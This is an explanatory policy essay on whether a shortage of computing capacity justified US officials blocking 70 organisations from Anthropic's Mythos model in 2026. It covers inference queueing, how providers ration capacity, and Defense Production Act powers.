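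The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* has favoured disclosure since 2017. Agencies should disclose a flaw "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The review board can also choose options between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling some organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, or limiting how the government may use it.

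Outsiders can check very little of this. The government has said it discloses more than 90% of the flaws that go through the process, but for years it gave no totals. The first public figures appear in ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a one-page document from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. It records 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023, including ten flaws that the board had kept secret in earlier years. It does not give the number kept secret, and the intelligence agencies do not track how many of the disclosed flaws vendors later fixed. Some flaws never reach the board, including those that an agency buys under a confidentiality agreement or receives from a foreign partner on similar terms. Apart from the duty to report to Congress, the process is set by policy rather than law, so a president can change it.

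AI puts this procedure under strain. Mythos found 231 critical or important flaws in a single Microsoft product in one month, about six times as many as the government disclosed in all of fiscal 2023. If the NSA uses Mythos to search foreign and domestic software, a board that debates each flaw will face far more cases than its founders planned for. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, both former government cybersecurity officials, argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the expected surge in AI-found flaws requires changes to the process.

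The process also covers only particular flaws that the government knows about. If an NSA analyst uses Mythos to find a hole in SharePoint, the board has to consider it unless an exemption applies, but if a Microsoft engineer finds the same hole, Microsoft decides what to do. The charter doesn't cover who may use a model that finds flaws, although refusing a software maker access could leave as many holes open as a board vote to keep flaws secret. So when officials opposed giving access to the 70 additional organisations, the defensive agencies had no guaranteed vote and could not appeal to a presumption in favour of disclosure.

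This does not show that officials objected in order to protect the government's store of secret flaws. Press accounts of the April objection do not name the NSA, and no source quoted in them mentions that motive. The original members also count against this explanation. Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco and the Linux Foundation all had Mythos from the start, and their software runs on a large share of the computers that an intelligence service would want to enter. An agency worried mainly about losing its secret flaws would have had more reason to object to those members on 7 April than to the 70 Anthropic proposed later that month.

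## How do new users slow down existing ones?

One source said some White House officials were worried about computing power. That worry assumes that 70 more organisations using Anthropic's machines would slow down the agencies already on them. Any slowdown would depend much more on what the new organisations run, and on whose requests the machines process first, than on how many organisations join.

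### What a request does to a machine

Large models run on specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which have a limited amount of very fast memory. The model's weights permanently occupy part of that memory. A request then uses the machine in stages:

1. The machine reads the prompt. It processes all the input tokens, in one pass or in several chunks, and stores intermediate results for each token in a working memory that engineers call the KV cache. This stage, known as prefill, ends with the first token of the answer.
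2. The machine writes the rest of the answer one token at a time, a stage known as decode. For every new token it reads back the whole cache and adds one more entry, so the request takes up more memory the longer it runs.
3. When the answer is complete, the machine can free the memory for another request.

Reading a prompt is mostly arithmetic, while writing an answer depends on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, as *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026) explains. Writing one answer at a time would leave most of a machine's arithmetic capacity idle, so operators group requests in batches. In each round, the machine adds one token to each of many answers, and a new request can join as soon as there is room, without waiting for the others to finish. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes this method,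 called continuous batching, as standard in modern systems.

A new request can therefore slow the others even when the machine accepts it immediately. Processing its prompt uses arithmetic capacity that the machine would otherwise spend on answers in progress, and its cache adds to the data that the machine must fetch in every round. Operators have to choose which users to delay. According to *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026), processing more prompts together raises the machine's total output but makes each user wait longer for a first token, while protecting answers in progress delays new requests.

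Memory limits how many requests can run together. The operator doesn't know in advance how long an answer will be, so it can't tell exactly how much memory a request will need. Once the memory is full, new requests must wait or the machine must discard stored data.

### Why a code scan is much heavier than a chat

In a chat, a person types a question and the model answers it. A coding agent, a model that carries out a programming task by itself, works in a loop. It calls a tool to open a file or run a test, reads the result and chooses the next step. Each pass through the loop is a new request containing everything that came before.

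*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 sessions by 43 developers who used Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents in their daily work. The sessions used 54.9 billion input tokens and 187 million output tokens, a ratio of nearly 300 to 1. At the median, a request reread about 119,000 tokens of history, added 875 new ones and wrote 214. An average session contained about 80 requests. *AgentPerfBench* (2026) reports that the ratio of input to output for chat is in single digits. In its tests of one open-weight model, the first token arrived after 267 milliseconds for chat and 2,224 milliseconds for a coding agent.

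Rereading 119,000 tokens from scratch at every step would be very slow, so providers keep the KV cache between requests and process only the new tokens. They could reuse the cache for 95.7% of the input tokens in Zhu and colleagues' data. But the cache occupies memory even while the agent waits for a test to finish or a person to reply. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) reports a median length of 36 minutes in a smaller collection of real sessions, the longest of which ran for more than two and a half hours.

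New users slow down existing ones most when many long sessions compete for the same memory. The machine discards the stored history of one session to make room for another. When the first session resumes, the machine has to reread its history or fetch it from slower storage, which may push out a third session. The machine then spends much of its time repeating work. Tiwari and colleagues found that the usual practice of taking requests in order of arrival makes this worse. Their scheduler favours requests whose history is still in memory and tries to predict which sessions will resume soonest. It cut discards by a factor of up to 2.6 and finished sessions up to 3.5 times faster, so an operator can gain a good deal of capacity without buying more chips.

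The savings from stored history also vary between users. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that reuse fell to 1% or less in programs that rearrange their material or fetch new material at every turn. So two organisations that send the same number of tokens could put very different loads on the machines.

Security work can use far more tokens than ordinary programming. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. If a chat exchange takes 2,000 tokens, an attempt that uses the full 100 million equals 50,000 exchanges. In an analysis of several cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so going from 50 million tokens to 100 million helps about as much as going from one million to two. A bank determined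 to find the last flaw in its payment system has a reason to keep using more tokens and no obvious point at which to stop.

The number of organisations is a poor guide to load. The sessions in Zhu and colleagues' data cost $9.70 on average at list prices, but the median was only $0.61. The most expensive 1% cost at least $178 each and accounted for at least 18% of all spending. The users were researchers writing software. Teams hunting for flaws with Mythos may differ, but there is no reason to expect their use to be more even. If organisations varied as much as these sessions did, four in the top 1% could add more load than 70 average ones.

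### How waiting grows as machines fill up

Queueing theory gives a simple first estimate of the delay. Suppose one machine takes requests one at a time from a single line. Requests arrive at random moments, and the time each one needs, its service time, follows an exponential distribution: most jobs are short, a few are long, and the time a job has already run tells you nothing about how long it still has to go. Let u be utilisation, the share of time the machine is busy. The average wait before service begins, measured in average service times, is

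u / (1 − u)

To derive the formula, let L be the average number of requests at the machine, including the one in service. On average, a new arrival finds L requests ahead of it, each needing one more service time, so it stays for L + 1 service times, including its own. The average number present in any steady queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average stay, which gives L = u(L + 1) when time is measured in service times. Solving for L gives u / (1 − u).

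A request waits one service time when the machine is busy half the time, four at 80%, nine at 90% and nineteen at 95%. The same extra work therefore causes a much longer delay on a nearly full machine than on a lightly used one. Nobody can work out how much 70 new organisations slow down existing users without knowing how busy the machines were before.

In an invented example, government requests keep a machine busy 10% of the time, and requests from 50 other organisations keep it busy 30%. Utilisation is 0.40, and the average wait is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67 service times. The provider then admits 70 more organisations with the same average usage as the first 50. The 120 organisations together keep the machine busy 72% of the time, so utilisation rises to 0.82 and the average wait to 0.82 / 0.18, or 4.56 service times. The load has roughly doubled, but everyone, including the government, waits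 almost seven times as long on average.

Suppose instead that the machine always takes a waiting government request next, without interrupting the job it is already doing. A government request then waits for that job, which costs u on average, because the machine is busy a share u of the time and a job in progress has one service time left on average. It also waits for any government requests ahead of it. If g is the government's own load and w its average wait, there are gw of these on average, so w = u + gw, which gives

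w = u / (1 − g)

With 50 organisations the government waits 0.40 / 0.90, or 0.44 service times, and with 120 it waits 0.82 / 0.90, or 0.91.

| Arrangement | Average wait with 50 organisations | Average wait with 120 organisations |
|---|---|---|
| One shared queue, all users | 0.67 | 4.56 |
| Government first: government requests | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Government first: everyone else | 0.74 | 5.06 |
| Government on a machine of its own | 0.11 | 0.11 |

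Priority protects the government from most of the effect of growth, and because the government's load is small, it adds little to the others' wait. With 120 organisations, they wait 5.06 service times instead of 4.56.

These delays add up for agents, because every request may have to queue again. If each request takes five seconds, a session of 80 requests needs about seven minutes of processing. In the shared queue, waiting adds about four minutes with 50 organisations and 30 minutes with 120. With priority, it adds about three minutes with 50 and six with 120.

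Reserving capacity for one customer protects it from any slowdown caused by newcomers, but makes the other customers wait much longer. If the government had an identical machine to itself, its average wait would be 0.11 service times whether the provider served 50 other organisations or 5,000. That machine would be idle 90% of the time, while the other 120 organisations waited an average of 2.57 service times for theirs. If they all shared both machines, the average wait would be 0.20 service times for everyone, including the government.

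Unlike the single machine in this example, a large provider has many machines, and a request can go to whichever is free. With ten machines at the same utilisation, the wait in a shared queue would rise from almost nothing to 0.25 service times, and would reach about 4.6 service times only at 98% utilisation. A big cluster can therefore run much fuller than a single machine before users notice delays, but by then it has less room for further demand.

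Queues grow longer when jobs vary more in length. On a single machine with random arrivals, the average wait is proportional to (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of service times divided by their mean. This factor is 1 for the exponential distribution, where c = 1. If a few very long scans raised c to 3, average waits would be five times as long. Batching complicates things further, because a machine that works on many answers at once slows them all a little instead of making some wait. The example shows how delay grows and how priority affects it, but not how long an agency would have waited for Mythos in 2026.

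### How providers ration capacity

Providers limit demand mainly by capping each customer's use. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets maximums per organisation for requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, with a separate limit for the Mythos models. Tokens read from stored history don't count towards the input maximum, so an organisation with a limit of two million input tokens a minute can process ten million if 80% of its input comes from storage. A "ramp limit" also caps how quickly an organisation can increase its use, which protects other customers from a sudden surge.

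These limits stop one customer from taking everything, but they are "not guaranteed minimums", as Anthropic puts it. Since they apply to each organisation separately, total demand can still grow with every new member unless the provider lowers them. In the example, keeping the other load at 0.30 with 120 organisations would mean holding each to 42% of its earlier use. A provider could do that without turning anybody away, but heavy users would find fewer flaws per month.

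Several companies also sell priority. AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost* describes how Amazon's cloud service charges a higher price per token to handle priority requests before standard ones and those in a cheaper tier called Flex. The French AI developer Mistral's *Priority Tier* likewise puts customers who pay for it first when load is high. OpenAI renamed its version Fast mode in July 2026. Its *Fast mode FAQ* warns that some requests may drop to standard processing if the service is degraded and a customer's traffic is growing too quickly. OpenAI also advises customers not to run large data jobs this way. The formula above explains why. The wait is u / (1 − g), so priority only works well while the favoured group's own load, g, stays small.

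Anthropic has also offered priority. Its *Service tiers* describes a Priority Tier, which put customers' requests ahead of all others if they committed for one to twelve months. By November 2026 Anthropic no longer sold the tier, which did not cover Mythos Preview. The tier was a commercial product, and Anthropic could still favour particular customers by private agreement.

A customer that cannot tolerate delay can pay for reserved capacity. Under OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*, a customer buys a fixed amount of use per minute, measured in dollars, that remains available at peak times. Amazon's version has a minimum of 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens per minute and targets 99.5% uptime. Use above the reserved amount goes to the standard queue, so a customer that reserves too little is still slowed by other people's demand. Google Cloud's *Consumption options* warns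 that capacity reserved for peaks sits unused the rest of the time, and recommends reserving enough for steady, high-priority work and buying the rest as needed.

US government customers could buy reserved capacity for a Claude model before the April dispute. In January 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Reserved Tier available now for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) announced this option, with one- or three-month terms, for an older and smaller model in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work.

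Providers can also delay bulk work that isn't urgent. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a half-price service for customers who can wait up to 24 hours for answers. Most batches finish within an hour, but Anthropic may slow them when demand is high, and requests that haven't finished after 24 hours expire. (A batch here is a set of jobs that a customer submits together, not a group of requests that share a chip.) OpenAI's *Flex processing* describes a similar service, with lower prices in exchange for slower answers and occasional refusals when capacity is short.

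Batch processing suits the code scans of new Glasswing members well, because finding a 16-year-old flaw a few hours later usually does little harm. Suppose the 70 newcomers in the example sent all their work as batch jobs, which the machine started only when nobody else was waiting. The government and the first 50 organisations would then wait 1.37 service times on average instead of 4.56, even with no special treatment for the government. If the machine could also pause a batch job whenever an urgent request arrived, their average wait would stay at 0.67.

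An agent that works in a loop benefits less from batch processing. If each request took an hour, a session of 80 requests would last more than three days. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, inside the batch, which avoids some of the round trips. Google has a "Deferred" tier meant for agents that take many steps and can tolerate a turnaround of up to 24 hours.

Finally, users can save the strongest model for the work that needs it. Google advises customers to pick a smaller model where it will do. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists Mythos 5.1 in late August at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, ten times the price of the small Haiku 4.5. Price is only a rough guide to computing time, but a gap that large suggests that Mythos needs more of it. A security team could have a small model sort through its files and send only the suspicious ones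 to Mythos. If that halved the new users' load on the Mythos machines, and the small model ran elsewhere, utilisation in the example would be 0.61 and the shared-queue wait would be 1.56 service times.

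## Can limited compute justify blocking wider access?

Nobody in the government has set out the compute argument in public. The Journal's anonymous source described only a worry, that Anthropic could not serve 70 more organisations without hampering the government's own use of Mythos. That worry justifies keeping the organisations out only if four things are true:

1. Anthropic's capacity to run Mythos is fixed in the short run.
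2. The new organisations would use enough of it to slow the government down.
3. Nothing short of keeping them out would protect the government's use.
4. The government's use is worth more than what the new organisations would do with the model.

If any of these is false, the case for a block fails, though a case for rationing may survive.

### Anthropic was short of machines

Officials had good reason to think that Anthropic was short of computing power. On 2 April, five days before the company announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that its server capacity was not keeping pace with demand and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which summarises the Journal's reporting, reports that the service that connects customers' software to Claude was up 98.95% of the time over the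 90 days to 8 April, so it was down for about 23 hours. Established cloud companies typically manage 99.99%, or about 13 minutes of downtime in the same period. Retool, a software company, moved to OpenAI because of the outages, although its founder preferred Anthropic's model.

The cause was growth that Anthropic had not planned for. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April. Dario Amodei told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that Anthropic had prepared for demand to grow tenfold in a year. Revenue more than tripled in the first quarter alone, a rate that would multiply it by about 80 over four quarters. Amodei argued that buying machines for 80-fold growth would have been irrational, because a company that then grew only tenfold would have eight times as many as it needed.

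In late March, Anthropic rationed its computing power by tightening usage limits at busy hours and temporarily doubling them at quiet ones. Developers who paid up to $200 a month complained that they used up their allowance in under 90 minutes.

Anthropic described Mythos as "a large, compute-intensive model" in a draft announcement it published by accident, The Information reported. The blogger Victoria, in *Anthropic's server proble*, quoted another part of the draft, where Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". So Anthropic itself had tied a wider release partly to the cost of serving the model. *Release tension* drew a similar conclusion from the price, five times that of Opus 4.6, and pointed out that a closed programme let Anthropic take on customers only when it had room for them.

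All this lent weight to David Sacks's suspicion that Anthropic had kept the original release small partly because it had less computing power than its competitors. OpenAI told its investors much the same thing in April, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, though as a rival it had an interest in making that claim. By May, the columnist Lee (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that the accusation had grown louder as people across the industry discussed Anthropic's reliability problems.

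Anthropic replied that it had restricted Mythos purely for safety, and Amodei said in June that withholding the model had hurt the company commercially. That harm is weaker evidence of its motive than it seems, because a company without spare machines gives up less by turning customers away. Safety and a shortage of compute could both have been motives. The compute argument doesn't depend on the motive, however, because a company that restricts a model purely for safety can still be short of machines to run it.

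Anthropic's denial at the end of April, "Compute is not a constraint", is hard to reconcile with the prospectus it filed in October. There it wrote that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The denial can be right only if Anthropic could find enough compute for the Glasswing expansion while remaining short overall. Whether that is plausible depends on the size of the expansion.

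### How long capacity stayed fixed

On 6 May, a week after the objection became public, Anthropic announced a deal to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. It expected to get more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". Its other large deals would take longer, with Amazon due to supply nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026 and capacity from Google and Broadcom starting to arrive in 2027. The Journal was therefore right that the deals it listed in April would take time, but SpaceX could deliver sooner because it had already built the data centre.

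SpaceX stated in its listing documents, quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month under the deal through May 2029, with a reduced fee while capacity ramped up in May and June. Anthropic's entire compute bill averaged about $1.5 billion a month in the first half of 2026, so the deal was a very large addition. Amodei told Chang that a company with enough demand and the skill to use compute well can always find more, though it might take a month or two.

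Anthropic began allocating the new computing capacity to customers on the day it announced the SpaceX deal. It doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding product for most paying subscribers, stopped lowering limits at busy hours for individual subscribers, and considerably raised the limits for software that uses its Opus models. It said the SpaceX machines would directly improve capacity for individual subscribers. Officials who feared for the government's access to Mythos had as much reason to object to this as to access for the 70 organisations, because subscribers' use of other models can also take up machines that could run Mythos.

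Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its prospectus. It runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and according to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview on the subject, it uses the three interchangeably. Its total compute may be fixed for some weeks, but Anthropic can change the share that runs Mythos much sooner.

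Anthropic's next steps suggest that any shortage serious enough to exclude 70 organisations was over by early June. It added about 150 organisations on 2 June. A week later it put the Mythos-class Fable 5 on general sale and encouraged customers to use it for very long jobs, such as an overnight review of all their code. At least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable, with no requests passed to a weaker model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The government intervened three days later over Fable's safeguards. At the end of June it allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" US companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).

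The June launches are weaker evidence about the position on 29 April. By June the SpaceX machines had begun to arrive, and Anthropic may have made the newer model cheaper to run, as the leaked draft had promised. The launches do show that limited compute would not have been a concern for much longer.

### How much 70 organisations might use

Anthropic has not published how much capacity Mythos takes up, but its prices, free credits and accounts allow a rough estimate.

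Anthropic promised 50 Glasswing participants free usage worth as much as $2 million each. If 70 more organisations used $2 million each on average, they would use $140 million at list prices. They might spread this over three months, or use it up in one if they rushed to scan everything. Alternatively, each newcomer could become a regular customer spending $10 million a year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that only about 250 of Anthropic's customers spend that much.

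To estimate how many machines a given dollar amount of usage requires, we need to know what each dollar of usage costs Anthropic to serve. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Those serving costs averaged about $397 million a month, compared with about $1.49 billion a month for all compute, including training.

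Mythos may take more than the average 15 cents of machine time per dollar of usage. At worst, Anthropic might have priced it at cost, so that each dollar of usage took a dollar of machine time, nearly seven times the average.

| Use by the 70 organisations | Share of serving capacity, at 15 cents per dollar | Share of serving capacity, at a full dollar | Share of all compute, at a full dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
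| $140 million over three months | 1.7% | 12% | 3.1% |
| $10 million a year each | 2.1% | 15% | 3.9% |
| $140 million in one month | 5.2% | 35% | 9.4% |

"Serving capacity" in the table means spending on paying customers. Including the machines that serve free users would make the shares smaller. Many subscribers also get more use per dollar than they would at list prices, so revenue understates the ordinary demand on the machines, and correcting for this would shrink the shares further. A few very heavy users could make the shares larger, since $2 million is only an average. The accounts also cover six months in which Anthropic's revenue and capacity both rose quickly.

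The most reasonable guess is that wider access would take a few per cent of serving capacity. Serving $140 million of usage over three months would take about 2,300 of Nvidia's latest chips, or about 1% of the number in the SpaceX deal, if each chip costs the April market price of $4.08 an hour and each dollar of usage takes 15 cents of computing. Even the worst case in the table, 35%, would take about 47,000 chips, or roughly a fifth of the number in the deal.

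The officials' worry could still be justified if Anthropic kept Mythos on a small, fixed group of machines. Adding 70 organisations with average usage would multiply the load from the first 50 by 2.4, and the queueing example in the previous section shows how badly such an increase can affect a machine that is already fairly busy. Anthropic could avoid this by moving a few per cent of its machines to Mythos.

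### Protecting the government without a block

Even if the newcomers did take a third of serving capacity, Anthropic could protect the government's use in several ways while letting them in.

In the queueing example, serving government requests first cut their average wait by about four-fifths. Anthropic could arrange this privately, and large technology companies openly make this kind of choice. According to Stratechery, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company gives new GPUs to its own products and research before its cloud customers, and that its cloud business would otherwise have grown faster. But priority doesn't help when an overloaded service goes down for everyone, a weakness that mattered in spring 2026.

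Computing capacity reserved for the government would stay available when other customers overload the rest. A thousand of Nvidia's latest chips would have cost about $3 million a month at the April market price, though nobody has published how many the agencies needed. Other customers would wait longer, which can lead to complaints. PYMNTS's *Amazon Says AI Rate Limits Are For 'Fair Access,' Not Capacity Constraints* reports that in 2025 some customers of Amazon's cloud service suspected the company of holding back capacity for Claude models to serve large clients, which Amazon denied.

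Suppose Anthropic set a quota limiting the 70 newcomers to a combined 1% of its serving capacity. If Mythos took 15 cents of machine time per dollar of list price, each newcomer could use about $388,000 worth a month at list prices, enough to process about 10 billion tokens and generate one billion. If serving Mythos cost the full list price, the allowance would fall to about $57,000. That would still buy the equivalent of 16 of the longest attempts AISI gave the model at its simulated network attack, but organisations with a great deal of code would find it tight.

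Anthropic could admit ten organisations at a time and measure how long government requests take before admitting the next ten. With two weeks between groups, the last of the 70 would get access after twelve weeks. This is slow, but Anthropic would be measuring the added load instead of guessing it, and could stop admitting organisations as soon as service got worse.

A government that expects to use a model heavily can pay for computing capacity in advance. Anthropic credits much of its improved revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and warns that short-term compute usually costs more. The market price of Nvidia's latest chips rose 48% in the two months to April. Buying ahead would not have helped agencies that wanted Mythos that week, but it would protect them the next time a developer releases a similar model.

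The best defense of the officials is that they could not check any of this. They could not see inside Anthropic's systems, and the company had its own reasons to sound confident. A customer has little reason to rely on a promise of priority without a way to tell whether the supplier is keeping it. Officials could have addressed this with a contract that set a maximum response time and paused new admissions if Anthropic missed it. In April, though, the Pentagon was still treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The feud made cooperation "much more complicated", according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026), although agencies could still use the company's models while the court case went on. If that is why nobody negotiated a reservation, the obstacle was the government's own dispute with its supplier.

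Blocking access also does little by itself to give the government more computing power. Refusing 70 organisations frees some machines, but unless the agencies have priority or a reservation, Anthropic can use those machines for subscribers, as it did with the SpaceX capacity, or for training.

### What kept agencies from using Mythos

The compute argument assumes that the government was using Mythos, or was about to, heavily enough for a slowdown to hurt. The NSA was using it in April, but for most civilian agencies the obstacle was getting permission. That month the White House budget office told Nextgov/FCW that it planned no policy changes to give agencies access (*OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'*, 2026), although the government's chief information officer had written to them about possibly releasing a modified version of the model.

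By June, many agencies still had no access to Mythos or no direction on how to use it to scan their networks. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026), a Nextgov/FCW report in Washington Technology, cites five people familiar with the matter who described the frustration of agency technology chiefs. They blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that Cairncross runs. One source said that many of the chiefs were "arbitrarily blocked" while they watched private companies use these models, and described a "general prohibition" on engaging further with Anthropic. Anthropic itself briefed the technology chiefs in early May, when the White House had issued no guidance.

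The five complained about permission, information and instructions, none of which more GPUs would have supplied. None complained that Mythos was slow. Even CISA was not yet using the model in June, though a White House official called its access "imminent" in Nextgov/FCW's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*.

The five sources were anonymous, and one was more cautious than the others. That person said the cyber director's office had lobbied for broader access in some cases, that technology chiefs did not all share the same concerns, and that agencies would still have to check the flaws Mythos found and decide what to do about them. The office did not comment.

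Officials may have been reserving computing capacity for future government use, since the White House was working to give more agencies access. Planning for that was reasonable, but future demand was a poor reason to leave capacity idle, because Anthropic could have let new organisations use it and reduced their limits as agencies joined.

### Whose work is worth more

Even if the machines were full, someone would have to judge whether the government's use was worth more than the work it displaced. The useful comparison is between what the government would lose by giving up a little machine time and what other users would gain from it, because no one proposed taking Mythos away from the government altogether.

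AISI's finding about token budgets suggests how to make that comparison. If each doubling helps about equally, extra tokens help less when someone has already used many. Suppose an agency has spent 100 million tokens searching one system, and a newly admitted hospital network has spent 10 million on a similar one. The next million tokens would raise the hospital network's chance of finding a flaw by nearly ten times as much as the agency's. The agency should still come first if a flaw in its system would do more than ten times the harm. That may well be true of a classified military network, but probably not of most office software. AISI's finding comes from simulated attacks, so it is only a rough guide to searching real code.

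The two kinds of use also overlap. Agencies run commercial software, so a company that finds and fixes a flaw in its product protects them too. Washington Technology reported that several federal technology chiefs, while waiting for Mythos, were asking industry to tell them about flaws as quickly as possible and help them patch faster. Denying software makers access to save computing power for the government's own scans could therefore leave agencies with more flaws to defend against.

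Any compute Anthropic gives to Mythos must come from something else. Stratechery calls this an opportunity cost, meaning the value of the best alternative a company gives up. It argued in April that Anthropic was already short of compute for its existing models, and that opening Mythos to subscribers who pay a flat fee would have made the shortage much worse. The argument supports limiting Mythos in general, but it also shows that comparing only the government and the 70 is arbitrary.

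Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Paying customers accounted for at most 27%, and free users for up to 7%. If the newcomers took 1.7% of the capacity for paying customers, Anthropic could make up for it by cutting training, research and internal use by about 0.7%. That would leave slightly less compute for future models and safety research. If the government keeps the newcomers out instead, it in effect ranks their security work below Anthropic's next model, and nothing in the reporting suggests that officials considered the choice that way.

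### When the argument would hold

Limited compute would justify blocking wider access in an emergency. Suppose a foreign service is breaking into federal networks through an unknown flaw, agencies need Mythos to find it within hours, every suitable machine is full, and the provider cannot separate government requests from the rest. Admitting 70 heavy users that week would do real harm. Even then, the provider could sign them up and let them complete their security checks while keeping their usage limits at zero until the crisis passed.

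It is also fair to ask why only newcomers should wait, since the 50 existing members and everyone using Anthropic's other models also take up computing power. One answer is that existing users have come to rely on the service, so cutting them off does more damage than making newcomers wait. That is a good reason to put newcomers last, but it weakens once they have waited months with unrepaired flaws.

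An exclusion based on limited compute should therefore end when more machines arrive or a priority arrangement starts to work, and officials can state that condition at the outset. A permanent shortage would not justify extending it. Anthropic told investors that it was consistently short of compute, but if that justified keeping new organisations out of Mythos, it would also justify turning away every new customer for any of its models. When demand always exceeds supply, a provider has to ration compute, and it can do that through usage limits without excluding anyone. Only security concerns could justify keeping an organisation out indefinitely.

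The five-week delay in 2026 was about as long as Amodei said it takes to find more compute, but a negotiation over security could just as easily have taken five weeks.

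## Can a government claim computing capacity by law?

A government that depends on a company's model can reserve a fixed amount of computing capacity in advance by contract, as some commercial customers do. The contract can also entitle the government to a refund if the service is too slow or goes down. A reservation for Mythos would have resolved the April concern about computing power, regardless of who else Anthropic gave access to.

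A contract needs a willing seller and money that the agency is free to spend. New purchases have been harder since 1 October 2026, because Congress has funded agencies through a stopgap law. The law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), bars agencies from starting a project or activity that had no funding in the previous fiscal year. Agencies that already pay for Claude can presumably continue, but one that wants Mythos for the first time might have to show that it isn't starting a new project or activity. Congress made exceptions, including up to $2.853 billion of defence procurement for national security systems.

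If the provider refuses to sell, or the agency can't wait for a negotiation, the president can turn to the Defense Production Act.

### Rated orders

Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct private industry for national defence. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. A president therefore cannot use the Act to seize a data centre.

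Title I of the Act is still in force and gives the president two powers that matter for computing capacity. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president may require a company to put contracts that promote national defence ahead of its other work, and to accept such contracts if it is "capable of their performance". The president may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which means deciding how much goes to each use. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, also applies these powers to industry through regulations called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System.

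An agency uses the priority power by placing a rated order, which is a purchase order with a priority rating and a statement that it is for national defence. According to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, the supplier must accept the order and fill it regardless of its other commitments. It may not charge more, or set different terms, than it would for a comparable unrated order. Under *Priorities and Allocations*, a part of the federal purchasing rules, orders rated DO go ahead of ordinary orders, and orders rated DX go ahead of both DO and ordinary orders. For emergency preparedness, the agency can also set a deadline for the supplier to accept or reject the order, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019).

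If the NSA had placed a DO-rated order in April for a set amount of Mythos use per minute, Anthropic would have had to process the agency's requests before those of its ordinary customers. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) describes this as queue-jumping, since the government gets the same product as everyone else, only sooner. He considers the authority well established because agencies regularly use it to buy goods and services, including software and IT services.

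Such an order would not have barred anyone from access. Anthropic could have admitted all 70 organisations the same day and still served the government first. Officials still could not have seen inside Anthropic's systems, but they would have had a stronger assurance than a private promise of priority, because a company that defies the Act risks criminal penalties.

The Act does not fit AI models perfectly. Congress wrote it with steel mills and tank factories in mind, as Rozenshtein points out, and a factory can promise a number of parts by a certain date. An agency ordering the use of a model would have to specify something like tokens per minute and a maximum delay. The agency and the company could also disagree about the price. Several AI companies charge extra for priority, so an agency might claim that a rated order entitles it to priority at the standard price, while the company might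 reply that the comparable product is its priority service.

### Allocation orders

The allocation power reaches further, because officials can use it to limit what other customers get. According to eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations, Commerce can issue three types of order:

- A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not arrived yet. Anthropic might have to hold some machines for agencies that were about to start using Mythos.
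- A directive requires a company to do something or to stop doing it. Commerce could tell Anthropic to move machines from training to government requests.
- An allotment sets the maximum quantity of a material, service or facility for a specific defence-related use, for example the amount of Mythos capacity that may go to scanning power companies' code.

Commerce's own rules restrict its use of these orders. Under *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (Federal Register, 2014), it may allocate only when rated orders cannot meet defence needs, or when relying on them would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. It must first write a plan that covers the quantities, the start and end dates and the effect on civilian customers. It may not ration at the retail level, and it must spread the burden equitably among suppliers, without making any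 of them give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market.

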